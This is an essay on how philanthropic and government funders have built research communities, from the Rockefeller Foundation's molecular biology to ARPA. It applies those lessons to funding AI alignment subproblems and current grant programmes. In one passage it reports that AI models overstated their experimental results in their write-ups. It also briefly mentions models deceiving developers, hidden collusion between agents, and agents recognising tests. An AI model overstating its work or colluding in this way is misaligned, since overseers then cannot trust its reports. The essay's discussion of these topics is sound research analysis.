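The difference depends partly on what one counts. Open Philanthropy's review of the subject describes a "hard" route to atomic precision, which uses microscopes to move single atoms, and a "soft" route, which relies on molecules assembling themselves. Drexler is among those who think the soft route is more promising. Lane and Kalil's examples of nanoscale research include genetically engineered viruses that assemble inorganic materials, which someone could count as a small step on the soft route.

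It is less clear that the initiative mainly paid for relabelled work. Lane and Kalil say that they never meant it to cover all nanoscale research, since much of chemistry would qualify, and that it emphasised new properties that appear only in very small structures. They also report that nanoscale papers rose from 1% of articles in widely cited journals in 1992 to more than 5% by 2003. But most of those years came before the initiative, and relabelling would raise the percentage just as new research would. Either could also explain why the National Science Foundation received 48 proposals for the six new centres it could afford. Settling the question would require comparing the same laboratories' work before and after 2001, ideally without relying on the word "nano".

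Drexler's programme may also have lost for other reasons. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) suggests that its advocates made enemies of chemists by disparaging them and by seeking popular attention before doing much technical work. Many chemists may also have rejected the programme because they thought it wouldn't work. According to the Foresight Institute's *a brief history of nanotechnology*, the historian Patrick McCray treats the conflict as one about definitions and the boundaries of science.

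Whether relabelling counts as a failure depends on what the funder wanted. If Lane and Kalil wanted to revive the physical sciences, they got roughly what they wanted when good chemistry received more money under a new name. For Drexler, who wanted molecular manufacturing, the same grants added almost no work toward that goal. A funder of alignment would be in Drexler's position if a call for proposals on "multi-agent AI safety" mostly paid for existing research on teams of robots.

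Defining the problem more narrowly would help, for example by requiring experiments on agents from at least two companies. The funder could also compare each proposal with the applicant's last five papers, and ask which parts of the work the team would drop without the grant. Applicants will sometimes slant their answers, but inventing a detailed alternative plan takes more effort than adding "safety" to a title.

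### What is scarce in alignment

Extra money can't add much research if something else limits the work. In the late-2025 post, published under the name lukeprog, Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, attributed most gaps to a lack of promising applications. The gaps he listed include policy work, model specifications, software that would let companies develop and run models in a secure computing environment, and technology for verifying international AI treaties. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said more bluntly that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress" and asked for founders willing to give up large profits.

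By Coefficient's account, grantmakers are also scarce. When it was hiring in spring 2026, it expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and expected that if it made one fewer hire, the money that person would have directed would usually go unspent for another year. It had also closed an open call for proposals so that staff could look for founders.

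Much of a grantmaker's value may come from avoiding grants for work that would happen anyway. Suppose a new grantmaker costs $300,000 a year and handles $30 million of grants, and that without much checking, 30% of the money would pay for research that wouldn't otherwise happen. If careful questions raise that to 40%, the grantmaker adds $3 million of research, ten times the cost. The grantmaker only has to notice which applicants would have done the work without a grant, and doesn't need to find new founders.

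Critics doubt that the shortage is as severe as Coefficient suggests. One replied to the hiring campaign by naming five established organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could absorb another $10 million. The critic added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to investigate organisations, then gives away millions on their advice. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want to depend less on Coefficient, some received a large grant too recently to be reviewed again, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Other projects would do some good with the money but fall below Coefficient's bar.

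Only part of that answer supports the claim of a staff shortage. If a funder turns down useful projects because others are better, money is still scarce in the ordinary sense. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting good proposals, and grantmaking.ai turned down the great majority of its applicants. Many of those applications may have been poor. But to claim that money isn't the limit, a funder would need to show that nearly all of them were poor.

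The shortage of founders and grantmakers is also partly circular, because a funder that recruits narrowly will find fewer suitable people. Commenters on the hiring post noted that several of Coefficient's recent graduate hires came from Harvard or Oxford, and that capable applicants elsewhere can't easily tell whether they have a realistic chance. The claim also doesn't carry over from new institutions to research. Most of Muehlhauser's examples are policy organisations or security projects that need someone to build and run them, whereas a university group with a good plan for multi-agent experiments may need only money and a reviewer who understands the plan.

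Where a shortage of founders limits the field, a large grant can just move them from one project to another. If the head of a new institute leaves a good job in alignment, as might happen with an organisation on the scale of Resolution, the worked sum should count that loss alongside the $1 million. Recruiting from outside the field avoids much of this loss, and prizes are one way to do that without first guessing who the recruits should be.

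### Whether AI can replace recruits

Using AI labour avoids some of these problems. A language model has no established career in another field, so funders don't have to pay four times as much for it to change topics, and using it takes nobody away from other alignment research. If it could do the work of a newcomer, a grant for computing time might fund more work that wouldn't otherwise have happened than a grant for salaries would.

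Results in mathematics in 2026 make this look plausible, because AI produced new ideas on problems that many strong researchers had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, along with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. The same month, an internal Claude model found the core of a much faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT with no human input, according to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026).

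AI has been less impressive at inventing ways to train AI, which is closer to much of alignment research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

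The contrast is probably due largely to how easily results can be checked. A mathematical problem is stated exactly, and a program can verify every step of a formal proof, so a system can make thousands of failed attempts without wasting anybody's time. In a training experiment, each attempt costs money, a small gain may be noise, and the system has to judge which result deserves a follow-up. Epoch tested one task with a few models, and models are improving fast, so a funder shouldn't treat 15% as a lasting limit.

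Alignment includes both kinds of work. AI should be well suited to the complexity theory and cryptography in the Alignment Project once someone has stated the right theorem. Working out whether a model is deceiving its developers is more like the training task. A wrong answer may also look convincing, so an AI system that overstates its results is a particularly bad substitute for a researcher on this problem.

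If AI does 60% of each project at negligible cost, a researcher can finish two and a half times as many projects, so the 20 to 25 people who work on aligning several AIs could do the work of 50 to 60. But a subproblem with no researchers would still make no progress, because nobody would be choosing the questions or checking the answers. For such a subproblem, a funder might start by paying one or two experienced people to turn it into questions with checkable answers, and give them a large budget for AI labour. If nobody can check the answers, a larger AI budget would help little, because it would mostly produce more text for those people to read.

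## How funders have built research communities in other sciences

Once someone has turned a subproblem into questions with checkable answers, other people still have to take the questions up. A research community is a group of people who work on a shared problem, read and check one another's results, and train newcomers. It needs:

- a problem that its members would describe in roughly the same way
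- methods that a newcomer can learn within a year or two
- journals and meetings where people can find one another's mistakes
- supervisors with time and money for students
- jobs for those students afterwards

A research community needs people at different institutions who read and criticize one another's work. Ten teams can win money from the same call and never read one another's papers. If a funder supports a single institute instead, the staff share a budget and a director, and perhaps nobody outside knows enough to tell them they are wrong. But an institute can start a community. The Hastings Center, an early bioethics institute that the Rockefeller Foundation helped to fund, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and published what soon became the field's leading journal, according to Muehlhauser.

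Funders easily forget about jobs, which are the last and most expensive part of building a research community. In 1938 Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division, called biophysics "an orphan subject". Able young physicists were interested in it but hesitated to commit to a profession with so few permanent posts.

### Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

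Weaver's programme is the best-known case of a funder deliberately building a research community. The historian Robert Kohler reconstructed it from the foundation's archives in *The Management of Science* (1976).

Until the late 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies mostly avoided choosing which research to fund. Between 1913 and 1933 they spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments at a few universities. Some of their leaders thought grants to individual scientists were no better than charity, and the trustees feared appearing to dictate the course of science. But universities grew so fast that the philanthropies could no longer influence all of them with general gifts. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, reorganised the boards into one foundation that would concentrate on research and choose what to support.

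Weaver arrived from the University of Wisconsin in 1932. He had no training in biology, but he thought the future of physical science lay in its application to living things. His first plan also included mathematics, the earth and atmosphere, and psychology. The Depression had cut the foundation's income, so its president removed nearly everything except "vital processes", and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. Kohler thinks the cuts helped Weaver because they left him a programme with a single theme.

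The financial crisis also led the foundation to suspend its grants to institutions, so Weaver relied on project grants of about $6,700 a year (roughly $165,000 today), usually for three years. The universities paid the overheads. Most grants went to people applying a technique from physics or chemistry to a biological problem, often in teams drawn from more than one department. Niels Bohr, George de Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive isotopes to study physiology. The Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules, for use in biochemistry.

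By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. If they were all of typical size, together they cost about $260,000 a year, or a little over $6 million in today's money.

Weaver relied on committees of outside experts at first, then increasingly looked for people himself. He also considered what the foundation's money would add in each field:

- Nutrition was important and growing, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it, so Weaver paid only for the biochemistry of vitamins.
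- Experimental embryology was small but healthy, and he was content to leave it small.
- Biophysics would have needed new professorships, laboratories and years of recruitment, which the foundation was unwilling to pay for in 1938.
- Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics already had departments, students and well-defined problems, and new instruments could quickly produce results there.

Most of the money went to the last group, especially to biochemistry. Kohler describes the foundation's ideal field as one with some success behind it. It didn't need a huge investment to start producing results, but it wasn't so well funded that returns were falling. Such a field is on the steep middle part of the S-curve described earlier.

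In 1936 Weaver wrote that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research without significantly changing its nature or quality. But he thought some work would not have happened without the programme, including work by Linus Pauling and the X-ray crystallographer William Astbury. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the programme, could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. Few of Weaver's grantees in biochemistry had been biochemists in the usual sense, and none were among the discipline's older American leaders.

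Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation coined the name "molecular biology" in 1938. The foundation turned to other fields in 1951, after the federal government had replaced it as the main funder of molecular biology, according to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*.

### How much credit the foundation deserves

The historian Lily Kay counted 18 Nobel prizes in and around molecular biology between 1953 and 1965, 17 of which went to people the foundation had supported under Weaver. The count doesn't show how much that support helped build the field, because Weaver looked for the best scientists he could find, and some of them would surely have won prizes with somebody else's money. The Swedish study of targeted calls had the same problem, though it could at least compare successful applicants with rejected ones.

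In 1982 another historian, Pnina Abir-Am, argued that the foundation's role was more apparent than real. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises the dispute. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation had sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences. But she called its policy a "colonisation" of biology by physics, and denied that it had directly helped molecular biology emerge as a discipline in the 1960s. By then the war had shifted research funding from private foundations to governments. Four historians each replied to her.

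The two sides are partly using "building a community" to mean different things. Weaver supplied methods and people who could use them, and Abir-Am doesn't really dispute that. But Weaver created few permanent jobs, and his grantees relied on existing departments and later on government money that he had not arranged. He therefore didn't build a community in the sense of supplying everything on the list above, though he probably did in the narrower sense of supplying the missing parts where the rest was available or on its way. The narrower sense should be more useful to a funder with limited money.

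It is also unclear whether Weaver really funded problems, since he named a type of method and then looked for people. By 1991 Kohler had concluded that Weaver mainly wanted to help individuals who worked across disciplines, whatever problem they were solving. García Deister makes a related point about the operon, François Jacob and Jacques Monod's 1961 account of how bacteria switch genes on and off. Historians often present it as the solution to a fundamental problem of the kind the foundation had identified in the 1930s, but García Deister thinks this reads the later success back into the earlier plan. If so, a call that specified exact questions in 1933 might well have missed the best work.

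### Cognitive science and the Sloan Foundation

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation tried to join several existing disciplines in the 1970s, which was harder. George Miller's *The cognitive revolution* (2003) gives a first-hand account. Miller, a psychologist, had helped start the movement and then lobbied Sloan about it, so he was not a neutral source.

Miller dates the idea to a meeting at MIT on 11 September 1956, where psychologists, linguists and computer scientists described work on what looked to him like one large problem. By 1960 several groups were studying the mind in this way. Harvard called it "cognitive studies", Carnegie Mellon "information-processing psychology" and La Jolla "cognitive science". Miller says the name hardly mattered until 1976, when the Sloan Foundation took an interest. The foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents,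 who wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind, chose the name "cognitive science".

In 1977 Miller learned that a member of Sloan's staff had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT, and was considering recommending that the foundation invest in artificial intelligence. By his own account, Miller argued "shamelessly" that the money would be spent on computers, and that AI was only one part of a larger movement. Sloan's sensitivity to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment helped his case. The foundation agreed to include six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy.

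A committee then met once, in Kansas City, to describe the new field. Its members soon became unwilling to judge one another's disciplines, so each summarised his or her own, and three editors combined the summaries. Their 1978 report had one figure, a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. The editors drew lines between the 11 pairs of disciplines, out of a possible 15, that already had some joint research. Sloan accepted the report and gave several universities grants on condition that they used the money to promote communication between disciplines.

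For a few years joint seminars and symposia flourished, and many scholars became familiar with work in other fields. Sloan did not follow up the programme. Some veterans of the programme doubt that it succeeded or that a single cognitive science exists, and Miller prefers to say "cognitive sciences".

Researchers continued to disagree about what cognitive science was after the funding arrived. When the psychologist Howard Gardner published a history that presented the field as increasingly unified, John McCarthy (1986), in *Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner*, objected that the book gave AI too little autonomy. Ash (2024), in *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?*, counts the participants' apparent inability to agree on what key terms mean among the field's most significant problems. For example, psychologists tried to use Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar to study how people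 learn and use language, but eventually realised that he wasn't interested in that question.

Sloan gave six disciplines reasons to talk, but it didn't give them a shared problem or set of methods. Miller credits one of its smaller grants, to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, with starting cognitive neuroscience, which may have been the most cohesive result. Two other foundations, McDonnell and Pew, later put $12 million into that narrower subject, including $1.2 million grants to six institutions, as Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. Its researchers agreed that they wanted to know what the brain does while people think, and brain scanners soon gave them a method that newcomers could learn.

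### The ARPA model

Weaver kept his post for decades and mostly left his grantees alone once he had chosen them. DARPA, founded in 1958 as ARPA, gives its programme managers more control over projects but much less time. Managers usually serve three to five years. They arrive with an idea for a programme, test it in discussions with researchers, and then choose teams without having to follow reviewers' scores. The teams agree to milestones, and if a team misses them, the manager can change its task, give its money to another team or end the project.

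Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify this discretion over programmes and projects, along with unusually flexible administration, as the core of the model. They think the model suits research with a practical mission on immature technologies that could improve quickly, in areas where the existing system of companies and funders works badly.

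A hypothetical example shows why the power to end projects matters. Suppose a funder has $20 million, each project costs $1 million a year for four years, and one project in ten will succeed. If every project runs its full course, the funder can afford five, and the chance of at least one success is 41%. If the manager ends three quarters of the projects after a year, the average cost falls to $1.75 million. The funder can then start 11 projects, and the chance of at least one success rises to 69%, provided the manager never ends a project that would have succeeded. If the manager ends half of the projects that would have succeeded, the chance is 43%, only slightly better than if every project ran its full course.

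This funding model therefore depends on early results being informative, and in alignment they sometimes aren't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders because they looked promising, but was disappointed by the results. A manager with one-year milestones would probably have kept that work and ended another project.

ARPA also built a very successful research community, but it did so with unusually long-term funding. In 1962 it put the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in charge of computing research. Licklider made large grants to a few universities, including about $2 million to start MIT's Project MAC, and let the laboratory leaders choose much of the work. His successors did the same. Students from these laboratories went on to staff the new computer science departments. A manager whose programme ended when they left after four years would have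 had trouble repeating this, since a doctorate alone can take longer.

Other agencies have copied the model with mixed results. *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes ARPA-E, for energy, and IARPA, for intelligence, as successful copies, but says governments have struggled to create others. The study by Popp and colleagues suggests that ARPA-E, at least, can attract newcomers, though that doesn't mean they stay.

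### What recurred in other fields

Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* partly to help decide how to fund research on risks from advanced AI. He chose well-documented cases that resembled that field as it was in mid-2016. His main finding is that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and calls for proposals, and that these "often work".

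Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised ethical questions that American doctors' organisations mostly left alone, and theologians and philosophers took them up. Funders spent roughly $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, perhaps $75 million to $150 million in today's money. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years, and people from the institute wrote the field's standard textbook. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did.

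Those courses created jobs, as did the ethics committees that most large hospitals set up in the 1980s. The demand for bioethicists came from scandals, court cases and government commissions, not from the funders, and Muehlhauser says that the early funders "got lucky". Europe had the same new treatments, but its medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence there. The comparison is imperfect because American foundations also spent most of their money in the United States. Still, it suggests that money alone would not have given American bioethicists their influence.

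Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, stayed tiny for decades. Its advocates sought publicity before they had done much science, and they disparaged the cryobiologists they most needed to recruit. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists responded by blocking cryonicists from their professional society and threatening to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Drexler's programme for molecular manufacturing had a similar quarrel with chemists. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the science in both cases may simply have been too doubtful. Still, a funder who hopes to recruit cryptographers into alignment has little to gain from telling them that their field has ignored the only problem that matters.

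Free-market economics grew from a meeting of 26 people in 1938 into the dominant economic outlook in the United States and Britain by 1980. Muehlhauser suspects it succeeded mainly because its policies benefited people with money to promote it. Alignment problems that companies neglect lack such backers, almost by definition. Environmentalism succeeded without them through mass public support, but a subproblem like multi-agent safety is unlikely to attract that support.

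Muehlhauser is quite unsure of all this. He warns that his account of bioethics, based on reading or skimming a few published histories, might be "substantially wrong", and that his quicker studies are even more likely to contain mistakes. He also found many of his cases in collections of notable philanthropy, which include few failures, so his phrase "often work" is not a success rate. Nobody seems to know how many fields funders have tried to build without leaving a record.

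### The case against steering science

Some scientists think funders shouldn't try to build research communities at all. In 1934 the Rockefeller trustees had Weaver's programme reviewed, and several of the experts consulted disliked the whole idea of planning. Henry Dakin, who ran a private biochemistry laboratory, asked for less plan and "more scientific opportunism". Simon Flexner, the head of the Rockefeller Institute, thought a plan would close off some research and tempt scientists into other areas to get grants. He also suspected that officers chose some projects because they fitted the scheme rather than because they were feasible.

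Fosdick, who led the review, conceded part of this in his report that December. If a foundation announces an interest in astronomy, he wrote, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it. But he considered the basic question settled in 1928. He took the advice of David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, who favoured supporting promising work even if risky, but doubted that money alone would produce large results. The foundation kept the programme and chose its projects more strictly.

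Both sides were partly right. Weaver's early programme had focused heavily on hormones and the biology of sex, fashionable subjects that he was relieved to give up in 1937. It also supported work on a supposed radiation from dividing cells. His 1934 pitch to the trustees included the hope that genetics would help to "breed, in the future, superior men". A funder's idea of what society needs can later look badly wrong. The instruments and the people who learned to use them had more lasting value, which didn't depend on the pitch.

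The best-known general argument is in Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962). Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Many helpers can solve it fastest if each watches the others and adds a piece whenever they see where one fits. A central planner would limit the whole group to what one person can see. Scientists coordinate in this way through publication, each choosing the problem that best suits their skills given what everyone else has found. Polanyi accepted moving money towards promising fields as long as scientific opinion guided the choice, but he objected to outsiders directing science towards practical goals.

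The argument works best where researchers can move freely between problems. Myers's evidence on how much funding it takes to get medical researchers to change topics suggests that they can't. A promising area may therefore go unstudied for years because nobody works on anything close enough to notice it. Companies also steer alignment research through the jobs they offer and the models they let people study, so a grant for a problem they ignore widens the range of problems the field works on.

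Polanyi's worry that a planner can see only part of a field is harder to dismiss. The Rockefeller Foundation dominated the funding of basic biology before the war, and Coefficient Giving now has a comparable position among philanthropic funders of alignment. If its staff misjudge a subproblem, few others can correct the mistake. One partial remedy is to give several people separate budgets and not require them to agree.

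Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, argue that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are poor models for solving social problems, though people often call for such projects. Both had a definite goal, and the government that paid for the technology was also its only customer, so it could run the work centrally and stop when the goal was met. Climate change, the paper's main contrast, has no such end point, and millions of people and firms have to adopt the solutions. Foray and his colleagues recommend long-term support, less central control and attention to how the results spread.

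Alignment looks more like climate change in this respect. A method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, and every company that builds a powerful system has to use it. Individual subproblems can still have a clear endpoint. For example, a four-year programme could reasonably aim to detect hidden collusion between two agents from different companies in nine cases out of ten. But the programme could meet this target using a test that the next generation of agents can recognise as a test. A research community that keeps looking for failures like this is then worth more than the result itself, which is a reason to fund one.

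### Which alignment subproblems are ready

In all these cases the funder found people in neighbouring fields who could contribute before a new generation had trained. The efforts differed most in whether those people shared methods and had somewhere to work afterwards. Weaver's biochemists and ARPA's computer scientists had both. Sloan's grantees kept their jobs in six separate departments but shared few methods, and biophysicists in the 1930s had neither shared methods nor somewhere to work afterwards.

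The table applies these conditions to five alignment subproblems. The entries are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Subproblem | Where recruits could come from | Methods a newcomer can learn now | Jobs after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Machine learning, neuroscience | Many, using open models | AI companies, nonprofits, universities |
| Control | Machine learning, computer security | Several | AI companies, nonprofits |
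| Agents from different companies | Game theory, computer security | Some, but no agreed test | Existing university departments |
| Complexity theory and cryptography for alignment | Theoretical computer science | Many, once someone has stated the problem | Existing university departments |
| Mathematical theory of agents | Mathematics, philosophy | Few that researchers agree on | Very few |

Interpretability and control meet all the conditions, but AI companies now pay for much of the work, so a funder building a community there would be late. The mathematical theory of agents has about three people working on it and resembles biophysics in 1938. A single call for proposals would probably attract a few curious mathematicians and lose them when the money ran out. A funder who believes in the subject would have to pay for posts lasting about ten years, and should expect to be the only funder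 for some time.

Theoretical computer science offers something close to what Weaver found in biochemistry. It has departments, students and high standards of proof, and its researchers can work on an alignment question without giving up their careers. It mainly lacks well-posed questions about alignment, which would cost a funder little to produce if it could persuade the right two or three people to spend a year on them.

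Research on agents from different companies is nearly as well placed, and it needs the help more than interpretability does. The main risk, as with Sloan's program, is that the disciplines stay separate. "Multi-agent safety" can mean auctions to an economist, intrusions to a security researcher and robots to an engineer, and paying them to hold seminars together may not change that. Funding one shared set of experiments first would give them something specific to disagree about.

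The sums needn't be enormous. If teams spend the $10 million from the multi-agent call over two years, they will have about $5 million a year, not far below what Weaver's 39 projects received in today's money. Weaver's money went somewhat further, because universities in the 1930s covered the overheads. The bigger difference is that his programme ran for about 18 years. Alignment researchers may not have that long, and a doctoral student who starts now won't finish for about five years. A funder who expects to need answers sooner should follow Weaver's early practice and recruit people who already have a doctorate in another field.

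## Funding programmes that have tried this in alignment

Several funders are already trying to bring people with doctorates in other fields into alignment. The oldest of the five programmes below began in 2024, so there are few results to judge them by. They are easier to compare by how they chose their problems, whom they attracted, and how much they depend on any one team.

| Programme | Money | Who set the problems | Main recruits | Stage |
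|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | A government research team | Researchers from many disciplines | 60 projects, announced February 2026 |
| Multi-agent call | Up to $10 million | A group of funders | Academic and nonprofit researchers | Applications closed August 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | A programme director | Logicians and experts in checking software | Running since mid-2024 |
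| Resolution | Up to $160 million | Its own research leaders | Alignment researchers, theorists, engineers | Hiring |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million at first | Its scientific director | Mathematics professors | Launched September 2026 |

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a long list of research questions. The team chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It arranged the questions by discipline, so an economist or a complexity theorist could go straight to problems in familiar terms without first learning the vocabulary of alignment research. The official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, also invited people who were only beginning to explore the subject.

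The team used its judgement, not a measurement, to decide which problems were "underrated". The organisers admitted that they gave more detail on areas they or their collaborators had worked on, and that many of the questions therefore concerned debate and similar ways of supervising AI. Geoffrey Irving, then the Institute's chief scientist, had helped develop debate as a method. The organisers probably overrated their own subjects, much as experts did in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. They also welcomed proposals on other problems and pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This made the call more open, but an idea from a company's own list is less likely to be neglected.

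The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. This process is close to the two-stage design that Myers's findings on medical researchers favour, since most applicants wrote only a short proposal. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor.

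Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Winners could also get computing time and regular advice from the Institute's researchers. The Institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones. A university can manage this more easily than a small group with no savings.

Three of the projects show how differently such a grant can work.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study mechanism design, the design of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to a good result. They and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time. They are also studying "memory design", because developers can make an AI system forget things, which nobody can do reliably with a human employee. A company might show a negotiating agent confidential figures if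 it knew that the agent would forget them after the deal.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can score well, and nobody can predict which an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The grant pays for tests at a meaningful scale, including tests of whether developers could use this predictability to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

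The third project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden goals.

The economists look like the clearest case of additionality because they are applying established tools to a problem outside their usual work. The Stanford team already had its method, but might not have tested it for this purpose without the grant. LawZero was already committed to designing safer AI, so the grant more likely sped up its work than redirected it. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so advisory board members may not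 vote on grants. The Institute could remove the doubt by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

The projects are too new for their papers to show much about the programme. But the Institute has an unusually good comparison group in the 41 shortlisted applicants who could get the same four weeks of help but won no money. If the winners publish far more alignment research than these 41 by 2028, the grants probably mattered. If both groups move towards alignment equally, as winners and losers did in the Swedish study of targeted calls, the invitation and the four weeks of help may have caused most of the shift.

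The AI Security Institute may not run the call again soon. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer. By August, the Institute said on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected other academic grants. It gave no reason. By then, Irving and two colleagues from the team that ran the project had left to found Resolution, which is a plausible explanation. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his own reason for leaving was his family's move back to the United States.

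About 740 applications failed, many presumably from people who had just spent days or weeks thinking about alignment for the first time. They would have been the easiest people to recruit for a second round, but the longer it is delayed, the more of them will return to other work.

### Multi-agent safety

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research on making AI systems better at cooperating. It started in 2021 with about $15 million of philanthropic money, after a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues listed open problems in the subject. Since then it has given grants, run workshops and a summer school, paid doctoral fellows, and helped organise contests at a leading machine learning conference. In June 2026 it launched the $10 million multi-agent call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Google's charitable arm, Google.org.

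The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* defines its problem quite narrowly. It points out that most current multi-agent systems each belong to a single operator, and asks for research on agents that different parties deploy. That should discourage applicants from relabelling work on robot teams. Applicants also have to identify "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" that makes a commercial solution unlikely. Few funders include a test for neglectedness in their selection criteria like this. All applicants will claim to pass it, so its value depends on whether the reviewers know what companies are already doing.

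The funders want work in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces and workflows that cross several organisations
- the behaviour of large groups of agents, including how new abilities emerge in a group and how networks of agents fail
- systems that let agents prove who they are, build a reputation and make commitments to one another
- ways to monitor and control groups of agents already in use

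The first area could produce the shared set of experiments that the subject still lacks.

Awards come in two sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, each for one or two years. The $10 million could pay for five grants of $1 million and 16 of $300,000. Nonprofit institutions anywhere in the world can lead a project, and companies can join as partners. Schmidt Sciences lets grantees spend at most 10% of an award on overheads. More of the money therefore reaches researchers, but universities have to cover the rest of their overheads themselves, as they did with Weaver's grants.

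The timescale is less suitable. Schmidt Sciences normally pays multi-year awards one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the next payment, though it can pay up front if a university needs the money to hire a postdoctoral researcher. Teams may spend the money on doctoral students, but a two-year grant is too short to cover a whole doctorate. The call is therefore likely to attract groups that already have students and want to give them a new subject.

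It is hard to tell whether the foundation built the community behind this call or the spread of AI agents did. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justifies acting now on the grounds that companies will soon have millions of agents communicating and trading with one another, a reason nobody could have given in 2021. The call credits three papers as its inspiration, one from the foundation and the other two from Google DeepMind and ARIA. Behind all three is a literature on groups of computer agents that goes back to the 1980s, so the foundation didn't have to build a research community from nothing.

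But the foundation probably made the money more useful when it came, because it had spent five years working out what to worry about. Its report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describes failures that don't occur with one agent, such as collusion and chains of destabilising reactions. Without that groundwork, a company worried about agents might have paid only for better security. The funders of early bioethics were similarly lucky, having trained people before hospitals and governments suddenly wanted them.

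The list of winners, which the funders expected to announce in autumn 2026, will provide better evidence. If many winners are past fellows, grantees or contest entrants of the foundation, it can reasonably claim to have built part of the community. If most come from economics or computer security and have had no contact with the foundation, it was probably interest in AI agents that drew them to the field.

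### Company money in public programmes

AI companies help fund both of these programmes. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. The worry is that companies might use a fairly small contribution to keep public money away from questions that embarrass them.

OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects the Institute chose and would only increase the number it could fund, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing is somewhat better evidence of this than the promise, because the Institute published its research questions in 2025 and OpenAI joined the following February, on the day the Institute announced the winners. Anthropic and Amazon, however, were backers from the start.

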